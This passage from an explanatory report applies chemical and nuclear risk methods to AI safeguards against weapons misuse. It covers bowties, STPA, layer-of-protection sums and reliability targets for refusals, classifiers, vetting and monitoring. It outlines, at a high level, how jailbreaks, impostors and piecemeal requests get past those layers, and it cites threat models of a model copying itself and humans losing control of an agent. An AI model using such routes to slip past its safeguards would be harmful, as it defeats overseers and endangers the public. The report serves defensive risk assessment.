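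None of these attackers has to get past all four of the company's safeguards. Someone with an ordinary account faces two. An impostor faces one, if the looser limits switch off the refusals and the classifier in the laboratory's field. The person who asks in pieces also faces one, because no single question is dangerous enough to refuse. The thief faces none, so the company would have to rely on its computer security. If staff also ban people for failed attempts, but learn of those attempts from the classifier, the ban is not an independent third barrier on the top line.

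Refusal training passes the barrier test because the barrier is the model's refusal, not the earlier training. When a request arrives, the model has to identify it as dangerous and decline to answer. The company can audit this barrier by trying to get past it, as OpenAI did when it measured Astra's refusals under jailbreaks. A usage policy that forbids weapons work fails the test because it doesn't stop anyone willing to ignore it.

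Jailbreaks defeat a model's refusal, so they do not belong among the threats when we apply the question that Cowley and colleagues ask about human error. An analyst who drew "jailbreak" as a threat, with refusal training as the barrier against it, would be counting on the protection that the attack had just defeated.

On the right side, the main consequence is an attack that kills many people.

| Mitigating barrier | Who operates it |
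|---|---|
| Staff notice the dangerous answer and ban the user, which cuts off further help | The company |
| A supplier recognises a suspicious order for materials and refuses it | Suppliers |
| Investigators find the person and make an arrest | Police |
| Doctors identify the cause, treat victims and limit the spread | Health services |

On the right side of the diagram, the company operates only the ban, which can't recall an answer that the user has already saved or passed on. Bowties don't generally have this shortage, and Johnson and colleagues observe that consequence lines often have more barriers than threat lines. A depot owner can build walls and install gas detectors and firefighting foam on its own land, where the petrol will spill, but an AI company's equivalent of a spill happens on somebody else's computer.

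### Choosing the top event

The company could choose a later top event, such as "a person holds a workable plan". The safeguards would be the same, but some would move from the right side of the diagram to the left.

| Barrier | "The model gives usable help" | "A person holds a workable plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, classifier and vetting | Left | Left |
| A ban after a dangerous answer | Right | Left, if the plan is still incomplete |
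| Suppliers' checks on orders | Right | Right |
| Police and health services | Right | Right |

With the later top event, the left side looks better protected and the company operates no barriers on the right, but the risk is the same. A reviewer who compared two companies by counting their preventive barriers could therefore prefer one only because it drew its diagram differently.

The later event also brings in threats that do not involve the company's model. A person could get a workable plan from textbooks, an accomplice or a rival's model, and none of the company's barriers applies to those routes. The company could not tell how often the later event occurs either, because it can search a sample of conversations for dangerous answers but cannot see who has a workable plan.

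One reason to choose the later event as the top event is that it is closer to the harm. A student who extracts a dangerous answer out of curiosity has caused the earlier event but may never plan an attack, so a company that counts such answers will count many that lead to no harm. The earlier event is still the better choice for the company's own safety case, because it marks the loss of control over the hazard that the company owns. A government concerned with every route to an attack would have more use for the later event.

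### Bowties published for AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and recommended bowties as a simple way to examine controls. They sketched one bowtie for a model copying itself during or right after training, and another for users bypassing limits on how many requests they may send, perhaps by opening several accounts or stealing other people's access keys.

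Both sketches depart from the rules that CCPS had published for process plants five years earlier. The sketch of users bypassing the limits lists three reactive controls: automated alerts for unusual activity, human review and suspension of the account. These detect, decide and act in turn, so they amount to one barrier. The sketch of the model copying itself lists the whole event going unnoticed as a consequence. That is a failure of detection and would fit better as a degradation factor. Koessler and Schuett meant only to introduce the technique, but the slips show how easily a sensible list of controls can lead to counting too many barriers.

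Touzet and colleagues include a bowtie in their overview of risk-modelling techniques. Its top event is that humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. One preventive barrier is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This can show that a barrier is weak, but it does not stop an agent that is already running. Interpretability tools, which help researchers examine a model's inner workings, can at most detect a problem, and someone then has to decide and act. A limit on computing power is a more plausible barrier if the agent can't lift it. The right side of the diagram lists human oversight among the measures that limit the damage, although by then humans have lost effective control. The example fills one row of a table, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished analysis, but a developer should not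 copy it into a safety case.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents and asked each to draw a bowtie for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. Some of the controls the developers relied on would pass the barrier test in form. Three developers had set time limits that stop an agent when it runs too long, and seven required a person to approve or revise the agent's actions. Fourteen had added checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly, often by asking another language model.

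Seventeen developers worried that their controls behaved inconsistently, often because the controls were themselves built on language models. One said that a model-based check introduces "another point of failure". Ten had trouble assessing risks, for instance because they had no reliable record of correct answers to test against, and a control that nobody can test is not auditable. One developer had used a disclaimer as a control and called it "a crappy solution". Lee and colleagues studied a single company and relied on what developers told them, so their counts do not describe the whole industry. They did not set out to apply the CCPS test, but their interviews suggest that many AI bowties would have fewer barriers if someone applied it.

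Koessler and Schuett warn that some bowtie diagrams need strong protection because they would help malicious people. A published diagram of the hosted model's threats would show an attacker which threat has only one barrier. The company may therefore have to show the full diagram to a regulator and publish a less detailed one.

### What straight lines leave out

Koessler and Schuett object that a bowtie assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. Cowley and colleagues say it is unfair to call bowties over-simplified. CCPS allows further diagrams beneath the main one to show how the supports of a barrier can fail. These diagrams add detail to a single line of the bowtie but do not show how one line affects another.

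Strengthening one of the hosted model's barriers can weaken another. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out that a measure meant to manage risk can itself be a source of risk. Suppose the company makes its classifier stricter. More genuine scientists are then blocked and apply for looser limits, the vetting staff have to hurry, and an impostor gets through. On the bowtie, the first line is stronger and the second looks unchanged, even though the vetting has become weaker.

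System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a different idea of how accidents happen. Its developers hold that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that are all working, as well as from broken parts. Koessler and Schuett describe the method in the version that Leveson and Thomas set out in 2018. The analysts define the system and the losses they want to prevent. They then draw who or what controls each process, what commands each controller can give and what feedback it receives. For each command, they look for ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the hosted model's bans, this might give four cases:

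- Staff do not ban a user who is collecting dangerous information in pieces.
- Staff ban a genuine vaccine laboratory in the middle of an outbreak.
- Staff ban the user after the last piece has gone out.
- Staff lift a ban too soon.

The analysts then look for causes. In an example from aircraft brakes, the wheel-speed signal can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, which gives two controllers false information about the landing at the same time. The monitoring staff could be misled in a similar way. If the classifier blocks a user's obvious requests but misses the rephrased ones, the staff see a few blocked messages and then no more, and may conclude that the user gave up.

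Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a model's answers. In one scenario, an automated policy checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed. A bowtie could show the checker and the override as two barriers. With STPA, analysts focus on the timing and feedback between them, such as whether the person receives a warning early enough to intervene.

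Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett also cite a textbook suggesting that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and has no standardised procedure. It also produces a list of constraints on the system's behaviour, rather than a row of barriers that an engineer can assign failure rates to.

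Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bowtie and using STPA for the complex parts, which is sensible advice for the hosted model. A bowtie would show managers and regulators where protection is weak and who is responsible for each barrier. STPA would be worth the extra work where the classifier, the monitoring staff and the vetting team depend on one another's decisions.

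## Counting the layers of protection with numbers

A bowtie shows which barriers are on each line, but not whether they are enough. To find out, chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They take one line at a time, estimate how often its threat occurs, multiply by the chance that each barrier fails, and compare the result with a target. The method is a simplified version of a much larger calculation that engineers first made for nuclear reactors.

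### Probabilistic risk assessment

In the early 1970s nobody could measure how often a commercial American reactor would melt down, because none had. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability instead. He proposed breaking a meltdown into small failures for which engineers had records, such as a pump not starting, and combining their probabilities. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, was persuaded but worried about starting such a study before anyone knew how to do it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

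Probabilistic risk assessment, as the method became known, uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Suppose emergency cooling fails if the pump doesn't start (probability 0.001), or if the grid fails (0.01) and the backup generator fails too (0.05). Power is lost only if the grid and the generator both fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets 0.0005. Either a pump failure or a power loss is enough to stop the cooling, so the analyst adds 0.001 and 0.0005 and gets 0.0015.

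An event tree starts with the first event of an accident and works forward. At each safety system, it splits into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. In an example tree with three ends, a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the containment building fails in one meltdown out of ten. These figures, like those for the pump, are illustrative.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency a year |
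|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | The core stays intact | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | The core melts, with little release | About 1 in 740,000 |
| Fails | Fails | Radioactive material escapes | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated that a person had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying soon after an accident at any of 100 reactors. Its probabilities had an estimated uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review. The reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the historian Thomas Wellock in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. They also objected that the executive summary ignored the uncertainty in its figures,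 and the NRC disavowed the summary.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Its list of weak points was therefore useful even though few people trusted its probability estimates, and regulators gradually began using the method again.

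### A simplified event tree

A chemical plant may have hundreds of possible accident sequences, far too many to study each one with a full quantitative assessment. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, say that LOPA takes a tenth of the time. In the mid-1990s, some draft standards would have required an automatic shutdown system of a fixed reliability for each severe consequence, with little regard for the other barriers a plant already had. The paper recalls that some of LOPA's originators needed the method to argue against such requirements. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell were among the originators, and were the main writers of the textbook that CCPS published in 2001.

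LOPA saves time by following only the branch of the event tree on which every barrier fails, and by replacing each fault tree with one round number:

Frequency of harm = initiating frequency × conditional modifiers × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

The initiating frequency is how many times a year the sequence starts. For equipment, it is the failure rate. For a human error, it is the number of times people do the task in a year multiplied by the chance of a mistake each time, so 100 deliveries with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error give 0.1 errors a year. A conditional modifier is the probability of a circumstance that is necessary for the harm but is not itself a barrier, such as a spark reaching the vapour. A barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed.

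The initiating frequency is a rate, and all the other terms are probabilities between 0 and 1. Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts multiply two frequencies, which gives a meaningless answer in "per year squared".

When several initiating events can lead to the same harm, the analyst repeats the calculation for each one, adds the results, and compares the total with the target. This is the procedure in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British industry and regulators issued together in 2009.

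### Rules for credit

A barrier that can be counted in the formula is called an independent protection layer. It must be effective, independent and auditable, the same conditions that CCPS applies to barriers in bowties. Assigning the barrier a number makes each condition stricter.

The PFD has to cover everything that must work for the layer to do its job. For an automatic trip, which shuts off the flow when the level gets too high, that means the sensor, the controller and the valve, plus the chance that a technician has left the trip switched off after a test. Bridges and colleagues say that new analysts find this the hardest rule to learn. The standards for safety systems include only the instruments in the PFD, so the calculated PFD of a trip can be far lower than the real one.

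A layer does not count if it relies on a component whose failure started the sequence. If a stuck gauge causes the overflow, an alarm that reads the same gauge does not count. If the cause is a valve that won't close, an alarm does not count when the operator's only response is to close that valve. People are components too, so Bridges and colleagues allow each work group, such as one shift of operators, to appear only once in a scenario. They have also seen companies count two sensors and two valves as two layers although one controller ran them all. The formula cannot handle such partial dependence, so the analyst has to go back to fault trees and event trees.

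*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also caps the credit for some layers. An operator who responds to an alarm from the plant's ordinary control system can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most, which means a PFD no lower than 0.1. The operator must have enough time to stop the delivery safely. The same cap applies to a trip that does not comply with the international standard for such systems.

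Finally, the duty-holder has to keep testing the layer and recording the results. For an alarm, this includes testing the operator's response. Bridges and colleagues find that most of their clients accept the need to test equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

### A fuel tank overfill

Suppose an operator fills a petrol tank from a pipeline and uses a gauge to judge when to stop. The gauge sticks about once in ten years. When it does, an alarm should alert the operator, and if that fails, an automatic trip should close the inlet. The target is one fatal accident in 100,000 years.

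| | Alarm has its own sensor | Alarm reads the failed gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | No credit |
| Automatic trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vapour ignites with people present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency of harm | 5 in 100,000 a year | 50 in 100,000 a year |
| Excess over the target | 5 times | 50 times |

The first figure is not pessimistic, because the British guidance does not let an operator claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, for an ordinary control system.

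In the left-hand column, the depot needs one more layer, with a PFD of 0.2 or lower. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes this step, in which the analyst converts the shortfall into the PFD that a new safety system must achieve. If an engineer then checks the wiring and finds that the alarm relies on the gauge instead of its own sensor, a gauge stuck at half full would give the alarm the same false reading. The missing layer would then need a PFD of 0.02 or lower, so another operator response, which can be credited with a PFD no lower than 0.1, would not be enough.

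The alarm would still help in sequences that start another way. Suppose planners also overestimate the room in the tank once in ten years. The gauge is working then, so analysts can credit the alarm with its PFD of 0.1. This second sequence adds 5 in 100,000 a year, which brings the total to 55 times the target. The credit a layer gets depends on the scenario, so a company cannot work out one PFD for its alarm and use it everywhere.

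Even a depot that met the target would still have to pass the ALARP test.

Fuel-storage companies made many mistakes with sums like these. After the Buncefield depot fire of 2005, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined their calculations. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists the mistakes, which included using optimistic figures for human error, counting the same operators twice and using reliability data that the site's own experience did not support. Some companies had taken a target meant for all the hazards on a site and applied it to a single event. A depot with ten tanks that did this for each tank could accept ten times the risk it intended.

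### Values taken from a list

Bridges and Dowell make the same complaint about the whole chemical industry. Analysts pick a PFD from a published list, and nobody checks that the layer at their own plant achieves it or is maintained well enough to keep achieving it. Local conditions often affect a layer's reliability more than its design does. A relief valve, which opens to release pressure before a vessel bursts, is much less reliable in acid than in clean gas.

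Many plants fit isolation valves on either side of a relief valve, and if someone leaves one of these shut, the relief valve cannot protect the vessel. Several companies shared their own studies of this with the committee that wrote CCPS's 2015 guidelines. The relief valves themselves had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 to 2%, but workers had left an isolation valve shut 1 to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged as sealed open.

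An analyst who takes 0.001 from a list could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 60, because the true PFD may be as high as about 0.06 (0.02 + 0.04). Testing only the relief valve would reveal just the smaller part of that error. The committee decided that a relief valve with ordinary isolation valves must count as 0.1 until the site can justify a lower figure. The site can do so with independent audits showing that workers leave the isolation valves shut less than 0.5% of the time, or by installing better equipment, such as a three-way valve that always keeps a path open to one of two relief valves.

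Plants could correct such figures from their own records, but the records are poor. Bridges and colleagues think a company should report between 20 and 100 near misses for each accident that causes a loss, including each time someone finds a layer already out of action. They estimate that companies in the industry actually report about two.

Some analysts also abuse conditional modifiers, adding them to a result that is too high until it meets the target. Bridges and colleagues advise leaving modifiers out where possible. They have found that analysts usually underestimate the chance that people are nearby, because accidents attract people. In one case, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers had gathered to investigate a problem. The tank's factor of 0.5 may also be too low, since the alarm may send the operator out to look. If the factor were 1, the result would double.

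### How far to trust the total

A typical input to LOPA could be ten times too high or too low, according to Bridges and colleagues. The errors at a site are likely to go in the same direction rather than cancel out, because the same managers, budgets and maintenance crews affect every layer. LOPA's originators conclude that a calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year is "meaningless and not supportable".

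This would rule out the tank's target and much of official practice. The risk matrix in the British guidance, for example, extends to 1 in 100 million a year. The case for drawing the line at 1 in 10,000 is also weaker than its originators suggest. They say reactor operators had to prove that the yearly chance of a meltdown was one in a million. They compare this with five published meltdowns, plus three that they say went unpublished, in about 9,000 reactor-years, and infer that the predictions were about 1,000 times too low.

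However, the figure of 9,000 reactor-years is the number of reactors now running multiplied by their average age, so it leaves out every reactor that has closed. The American regulator's goal of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years is also much less strict than one in a million, and five accidents in 9,000 reactor-years is about six times that rate. This large excess still supports the general warning about very small numbers, but it does not establish how small a number must be before it becomes meaningless.

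The originators advise distrusting the numbers but trusting comparisons between safety measures. For the tank, losing the alarm's credit makes the result ten times worse whether the gauge sticks once a year or once a century, because the gauge's failure rate appears in both columns and cancels out.

### The same sum for the hosted model

The hosted model's first threat is a person with an ordinary account who wants help with causing mass harm. Every number in this sum is invented:

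- Serious attempts: 10 a year
- The model fails to refuse: 0.1
- The classifier fails to block the exchange: 0.1
- Monitoring fails to catch the person in time for a ban: 0.1
- An attempt that gets help goes on to succeed: 0.01
- Frequency of harm: 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 a year

That is ten times the target for the tank, and even that target may be too lenient for an attack that could kill far more people than a tank fire.

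Account vetting gets no credit here because ordinary customers never go through it. Monitoring also gets none if it depends on the classifier's flags, like the alarm that reads the failed gauge. In that case, the frequency of harm rises to 1 in 1,000 a year, 100 times the target.

The last probability, 0.01, is a conditional modifier. It already includes the chance that a supplier refuses an order or that the police make an arrest, so the company can't also count suppliers and police as layers. The calculation also assumes that someone stopped by the safeguards does not try again.

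LOPA has a correction for layers that face frequent demands, but an AI company should not use it. When demands on the first layer come more than twice as often as tests, Bridges and colleagues replace the initiating frequency and that layer's PFD with the layer's own failure rate. With ten demands a year, one test a year and a PFD of 0.01, the estimated frequency of demands getting past the layer drops from 0.1 to 0.02 a year. The correction suits a device that works until it breaks. A model can refuse one wording of a request and comply with the next, so each attempt has its own chance of getting through, and the company has to count all ten.

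### Measurements and guesses

| Input | Invented value | What the company could do today |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | Count the suspicious requests it catches, then guess how many it missed and how many were serious |
| Refusal fails | 0.1 | Measure it with jailbreak tests |
| Classifier fails | 0.1 | Measure it in the same way |
| Monitoring fails | 0.1 | Measure it with test accounts that imitate an attacker |
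| Helped attempt succeeds | 0.01 | Ask experts to guess |

Refusals are the easiest layer to measure. OpenAI's jailbreak tests imply a PFD of 0.085 for Astra and 0.41 for its predecessor. If the hosted model's refusals were as weak as the predecessor's, the result would be about four times worse. But OpenAI tested only refusals of cyber requests, using its own set of jailbreaks. A company that used 0.085 for requests about weapons would repeat the mistake of an analyst who takes a relief valve's figure from clean gas and uses it for acid.

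Researchers who model AI risk face the same shortage of data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify the gaps. Incident records rarely show what part AI played. Experts can fill the gaps with estimates, but they struggle to give informed ones without any data to start from. The problem may also get worse as criminals come to use AI routinely, because researchers will find it harder to know how often attacks would have succeeded without it.

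Jackson and colleagues review a method by Murray and co-workers that has much the same structure as LOPA. It multiplies the frequency of initiating events by the probability that an attacker completes each step, and then by the size of the harm. Murray and co-workers ask experts for ranges instead of single values and run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, so the result is also a range. A companion study applied this method to cyberattacks. It started from models' scores on two hacking benchmarks and asked human experts and language models playing experts what each score implied for an attacker's chances. A range shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out, but its width still depends on the experts' guesses.

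Both methods also multiply inputs as if they were independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models assume independence with little justification, and that even five inputs form ten pairs, any of which might be linked. The hosted model has five inputs, and two of them, the number of attempts and the chance of success, are likely linked because publicity about a successful attack could attract both more attackers and better ones.

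Even if the company measured all three safeguards perfectly, the result would still depend on the two guesses. With one attempt a year and a 0.001 chance of success, the frequency of harm is 1 in a million a year, a tenth of the target. With 100 attempts a year and a 0.1 chance, it is 1 in 100 a year, a thousand times the target. So the company cannot use the calculation to show that the hosted model meets the target, but it can use it to choose between safeguards. For example, a second classifier that stops 90% of the attempts that get past everything else would cut the risk by 90%, whether the company faces one attempt a year or 100.

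## Setting a reliability target for a safeguard and showing it is met

The company that runs the hosted model can take credit for a second classifier only after showing that the classifier stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. Engineers who install automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants have to meet a similar requirement. They use IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety, which is the part of a plant's safety that depends on automatic systems working correctly. The standard grades each automatic safety function by safety integrity level (SIL).

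### Four bands of reliability

| SIL | Demands once a year or less: chance of failure per demand | More frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

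The middle column applies to a trip that stops a petrol tank from overflowing, and the right-hand column to a car's electronic steering. The targets in the two columns are equivalent at one demand a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so a trip that is needed once a year and fails once in 100 demands fails about once in a million hours.

The gap in the risk sum determines the SIL. When the tank's alarm had its own sensor, the missing layer needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.2, which is too weak a requirement to need a SIL. When the alarm shared the faulty gauge, the missing layer needed a PFD of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band. The operator should specify a PFD of 0.02 when ordering the system, rather than just SIL 1, because a system with a PFD of 0.08 is also SIL 1 but would leave the frequency of harm at four times the target. If the gap is too large even for SIL 4,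 the operator has to add other kinds of protection or change the design.

### Hidden failures and the test interval

An overfill trip may sit idle for years. If its valve seizes, nobody finds out until a technician tests the valve or the tank overflows. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such failures.

Suppose hidden failures occur λ times a year and technicians test the trip every T years. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average the trip stays broken for half the interval, T/2. It is therefore out of action for this fraction of the time:

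Average PFD = λ × T / 2

If a safeguard has 0.02 hidden failures a year, testing it every year gives a PFD of 0.01 and testing it every five years gives 0.05. The formula is an approximation that works when λ × T is small and technicians carry out every test, find every hidden failure and repair it at once.

A test that misses some failures can raise the PFD more than a late test does. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until the operator replaces the trip after 20 years. The failures that the test finds contribute 0.018 × 1 / 2 = 0.009 to the PFD, and the others contribute 0.002 × 20 / 2 = 0.02. The total is 0.029, almost three times the PFD with a perfect test.

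According to the formula, monthly tests would lower the PFD to 0.0008, which is in the SIL 3 band. But for the operator to claim SIL 3, IEC 61508 also requires the system to have enough redundancy and every device in it to come from a design process good enough for SIL 3.

The formula has a limited use for the hosted model. A classifier cannot seize up, but an engineer can disconnect it by mistake, for example through a faulty software update. If this happens twice a year and staff check once a month, the classifier is off about 8% of the time. An automatic daily check cuts that to 0.3%. The company must add this figure to the chance that a working classifier misses a dangerous request, and it needs a different kind of evidence to estimate that chance.

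### Random and systematic failures

Valves and sensors fail at random. Corrosion may seize one valve this year and a similar one six years later, but records from many valves give a fairly stable failure rate. Software, by contrast, fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or writing it, and every copy contains the same mistake. Engineers call this a systematic failure.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a program that can fail whenever two of its parts wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. Only a design change can fix this fault, and a backup computer running the same program would have it too.

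Safety standards therefore prescribe how to develop software rather than require a measured failure rate. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the tables in which engineers look up the safety measures that each SIL requires at each step of development. The numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures. If a supplier describes its software as "SIL 3", it means that the developers followed the process for SIL 3, not that anyone has observed the software failing less than once in 1,000 demands. Adler and Klaes point out that the standards do not state how effective the software measures have to be.

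### Aviation's levels and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation also grades software by how it was developed, but engineers first assign each function a design assurance level, from A to E, based on how severe its failure would be. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) matches these levels to approximate failure rates.

| Level | Severity of a failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
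| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No effect | None |

These limits apply to a function of the aircraft as a whole. According to DO-178C, the aviation software standard that Lohn quotes, the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The software's level determines how thoroughly engineers must test it. At level C, they must show that their tests have run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

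All of this depends on judging the severity correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure. In the accidents, that failure also set off several other warnings, which the pilots had to deal with at the same time. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the pilots were wrong and had made reliance on one sensor seem acceptable.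 A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled that design out, because regulators do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

MCAS worked as specified, so more careful coding would not have prevented the crashes. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it rated a dangerous answer as a moderate failure because it expected suppliers or the police to stop the attacker, without ever having tested whether they would.

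### What counts as a demand on an AI safeguard

Before the company can measure a PFD for the hosted model, it has to decide what counts as one demand. A demand could be a request, a conversation or a campaign, meaning everything one person tries across all their accounts in pursuit of one harmful goal.

The choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the classifier misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and an attacker words a request in 100 different ways. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the classifier recognises the subject either in every wording or in none, the chance stays at 1%. A real classifier is likely to be somewhere in between. A campaign can also be less likely to succeed than a single request, because a usable plan may require 20 answers and staff may ban the user before the last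 one.

The company therefore can't calculate the PFD for a campaign from its PFD for a single request. It has to test whole campaigns, because the risk sum in the last section counts serious attempts by people, and one attempt may involve hundreds of requests. Conversations are easier to count, but an attacker who fails in one can open another, so one attempt can span several conversations.

### How many trials a claim needs

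Suppose testers run 300 realistic campaigns and the safeguards stop all of them. If the true PFD were 0.01, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The company can then claim a PFD of about 0.01 or lower with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the target PFD, if nothing gets through.

| PFD to support at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
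|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 30 | About 50 |
| 0.01 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

If a campaign gets through and the company repairs the weakness, it has to start the count again, because the earlier successes were for a different version of the safeguard. Retraining the model or the classifier raises the same problem, and AI companies retrain far more often than a depot replaces a valve.

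The trials must also be independent and resemble the real demands. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak may amount to little more than one trial. Resemblance is especially hard to achieve because attackers will look for inputs the testers missed.

Realistic trials take a lot of expert time. If an expert spends 40 hours on each campaign, 300 campaigns take about seven person-years and 30,000 take about 700. Automated attackers would require much less expert time, but the result would apply to human attackers only if the two behaved in much the same way.

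Manufacturers sometimes avoid such tests by pointing to a long record of use without failures. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that SIL 4 would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34 years of continuous use for 1,000 identical devices. An AI company may have a billion conversations a month, but it would struggle to show that its safeguard had not failed in any of them. A dangerous conversation that the safeguard missed looks like any other in the company's records, with no visible sign like the petrol spilled after a missed overfill. Random checks would not help much, because if one conversation in a million is dangerous, staff would have to read about 300 million to find 300 dangerous ones.

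### Heavy traffic and false alarms

The more demands there are, the lower the PFD has to be. Suppose the company accepts one serious campaign getting past its safeguards every ten years. With 10 campaigns a year, it needs a PFD of 0.01. With 1,000 a year, it needs 0.0001, and the clean trials required rise from 300 to 30,000, even though the safeguards are the same.

Lohn made a similar calculation for image recognition. The best systems in 2020 made mistakes on more than 1% of images, so they could reach SIL 1 at most, counting failures per use. If every mistake counted as a failure, a system processing ten images a second would have needed 99.999997% accuracy to reach even level D.

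Heavy traffic also means more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the hosted model's billion monthly conversations are dangerous. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it raises 900 correct flags and about a million wrong ones. Spending five minutes on each flag would take more than 500 full-time staff.

A second classifier could check the flagged conversations before a person sees them. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, staff would have about 11,000 flags to read, but the two classifiers together would miss 14.5% of dangerous conversations, up from 10% with the first alone. Adding a classifier this way makes the safeguard more practical but less reliable. A second classifier that independently blocked conversations the first had let through would make the safeguard more reliable, but it would add false alarms.

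An overfill trip has an easier task than the hosted model's classifier, because a level switch can tell a full tank from a half-full one, and closing the valve unnecessarily usually only delays a delivery. Adler and Klaes note that even in machinery, a shutdown at the wrong moment can be dangerous. Likewise, people could die if the classifier blocked a hospital during an outbreak. A classifier that blocks everything has a PFD of zero, so the company needs a limit on false alarms as well as a target PFD, and it has to meet both with the same settings.

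### Early proposals for AI

A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read this as a near-ban. They list the properties that AI could make harder to achieve, including predictable behaviour and a testable design. Braband and Schäbe, who worked for Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry more narrowly. It refers to AI that corrects faults in a control system, and they argue that it does not cover AI performing the system's main task. Their reading fits the wording better, but a neural network doing the main task would still be hard to predict and test.

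Braband and Schäbe proposed treating an AI model's mistakes like random hardware failures. Each safety integrity level (SIL) sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and the model's mistakes would count toward that maximum. An assessor would also check the model's mathematics and whether its training data matched the conditions of use.

Adler and Klaes considered another route, in which a standard would prescribe AI development measures for each SIL, as it does for ordinary software. They doubted this would work. SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks typically made between one mistake in 10 and one in 1,000. They preferred an assurance case, a broader form of the safety case, in which developers justify the measures they chose for a particular system.

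### Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods

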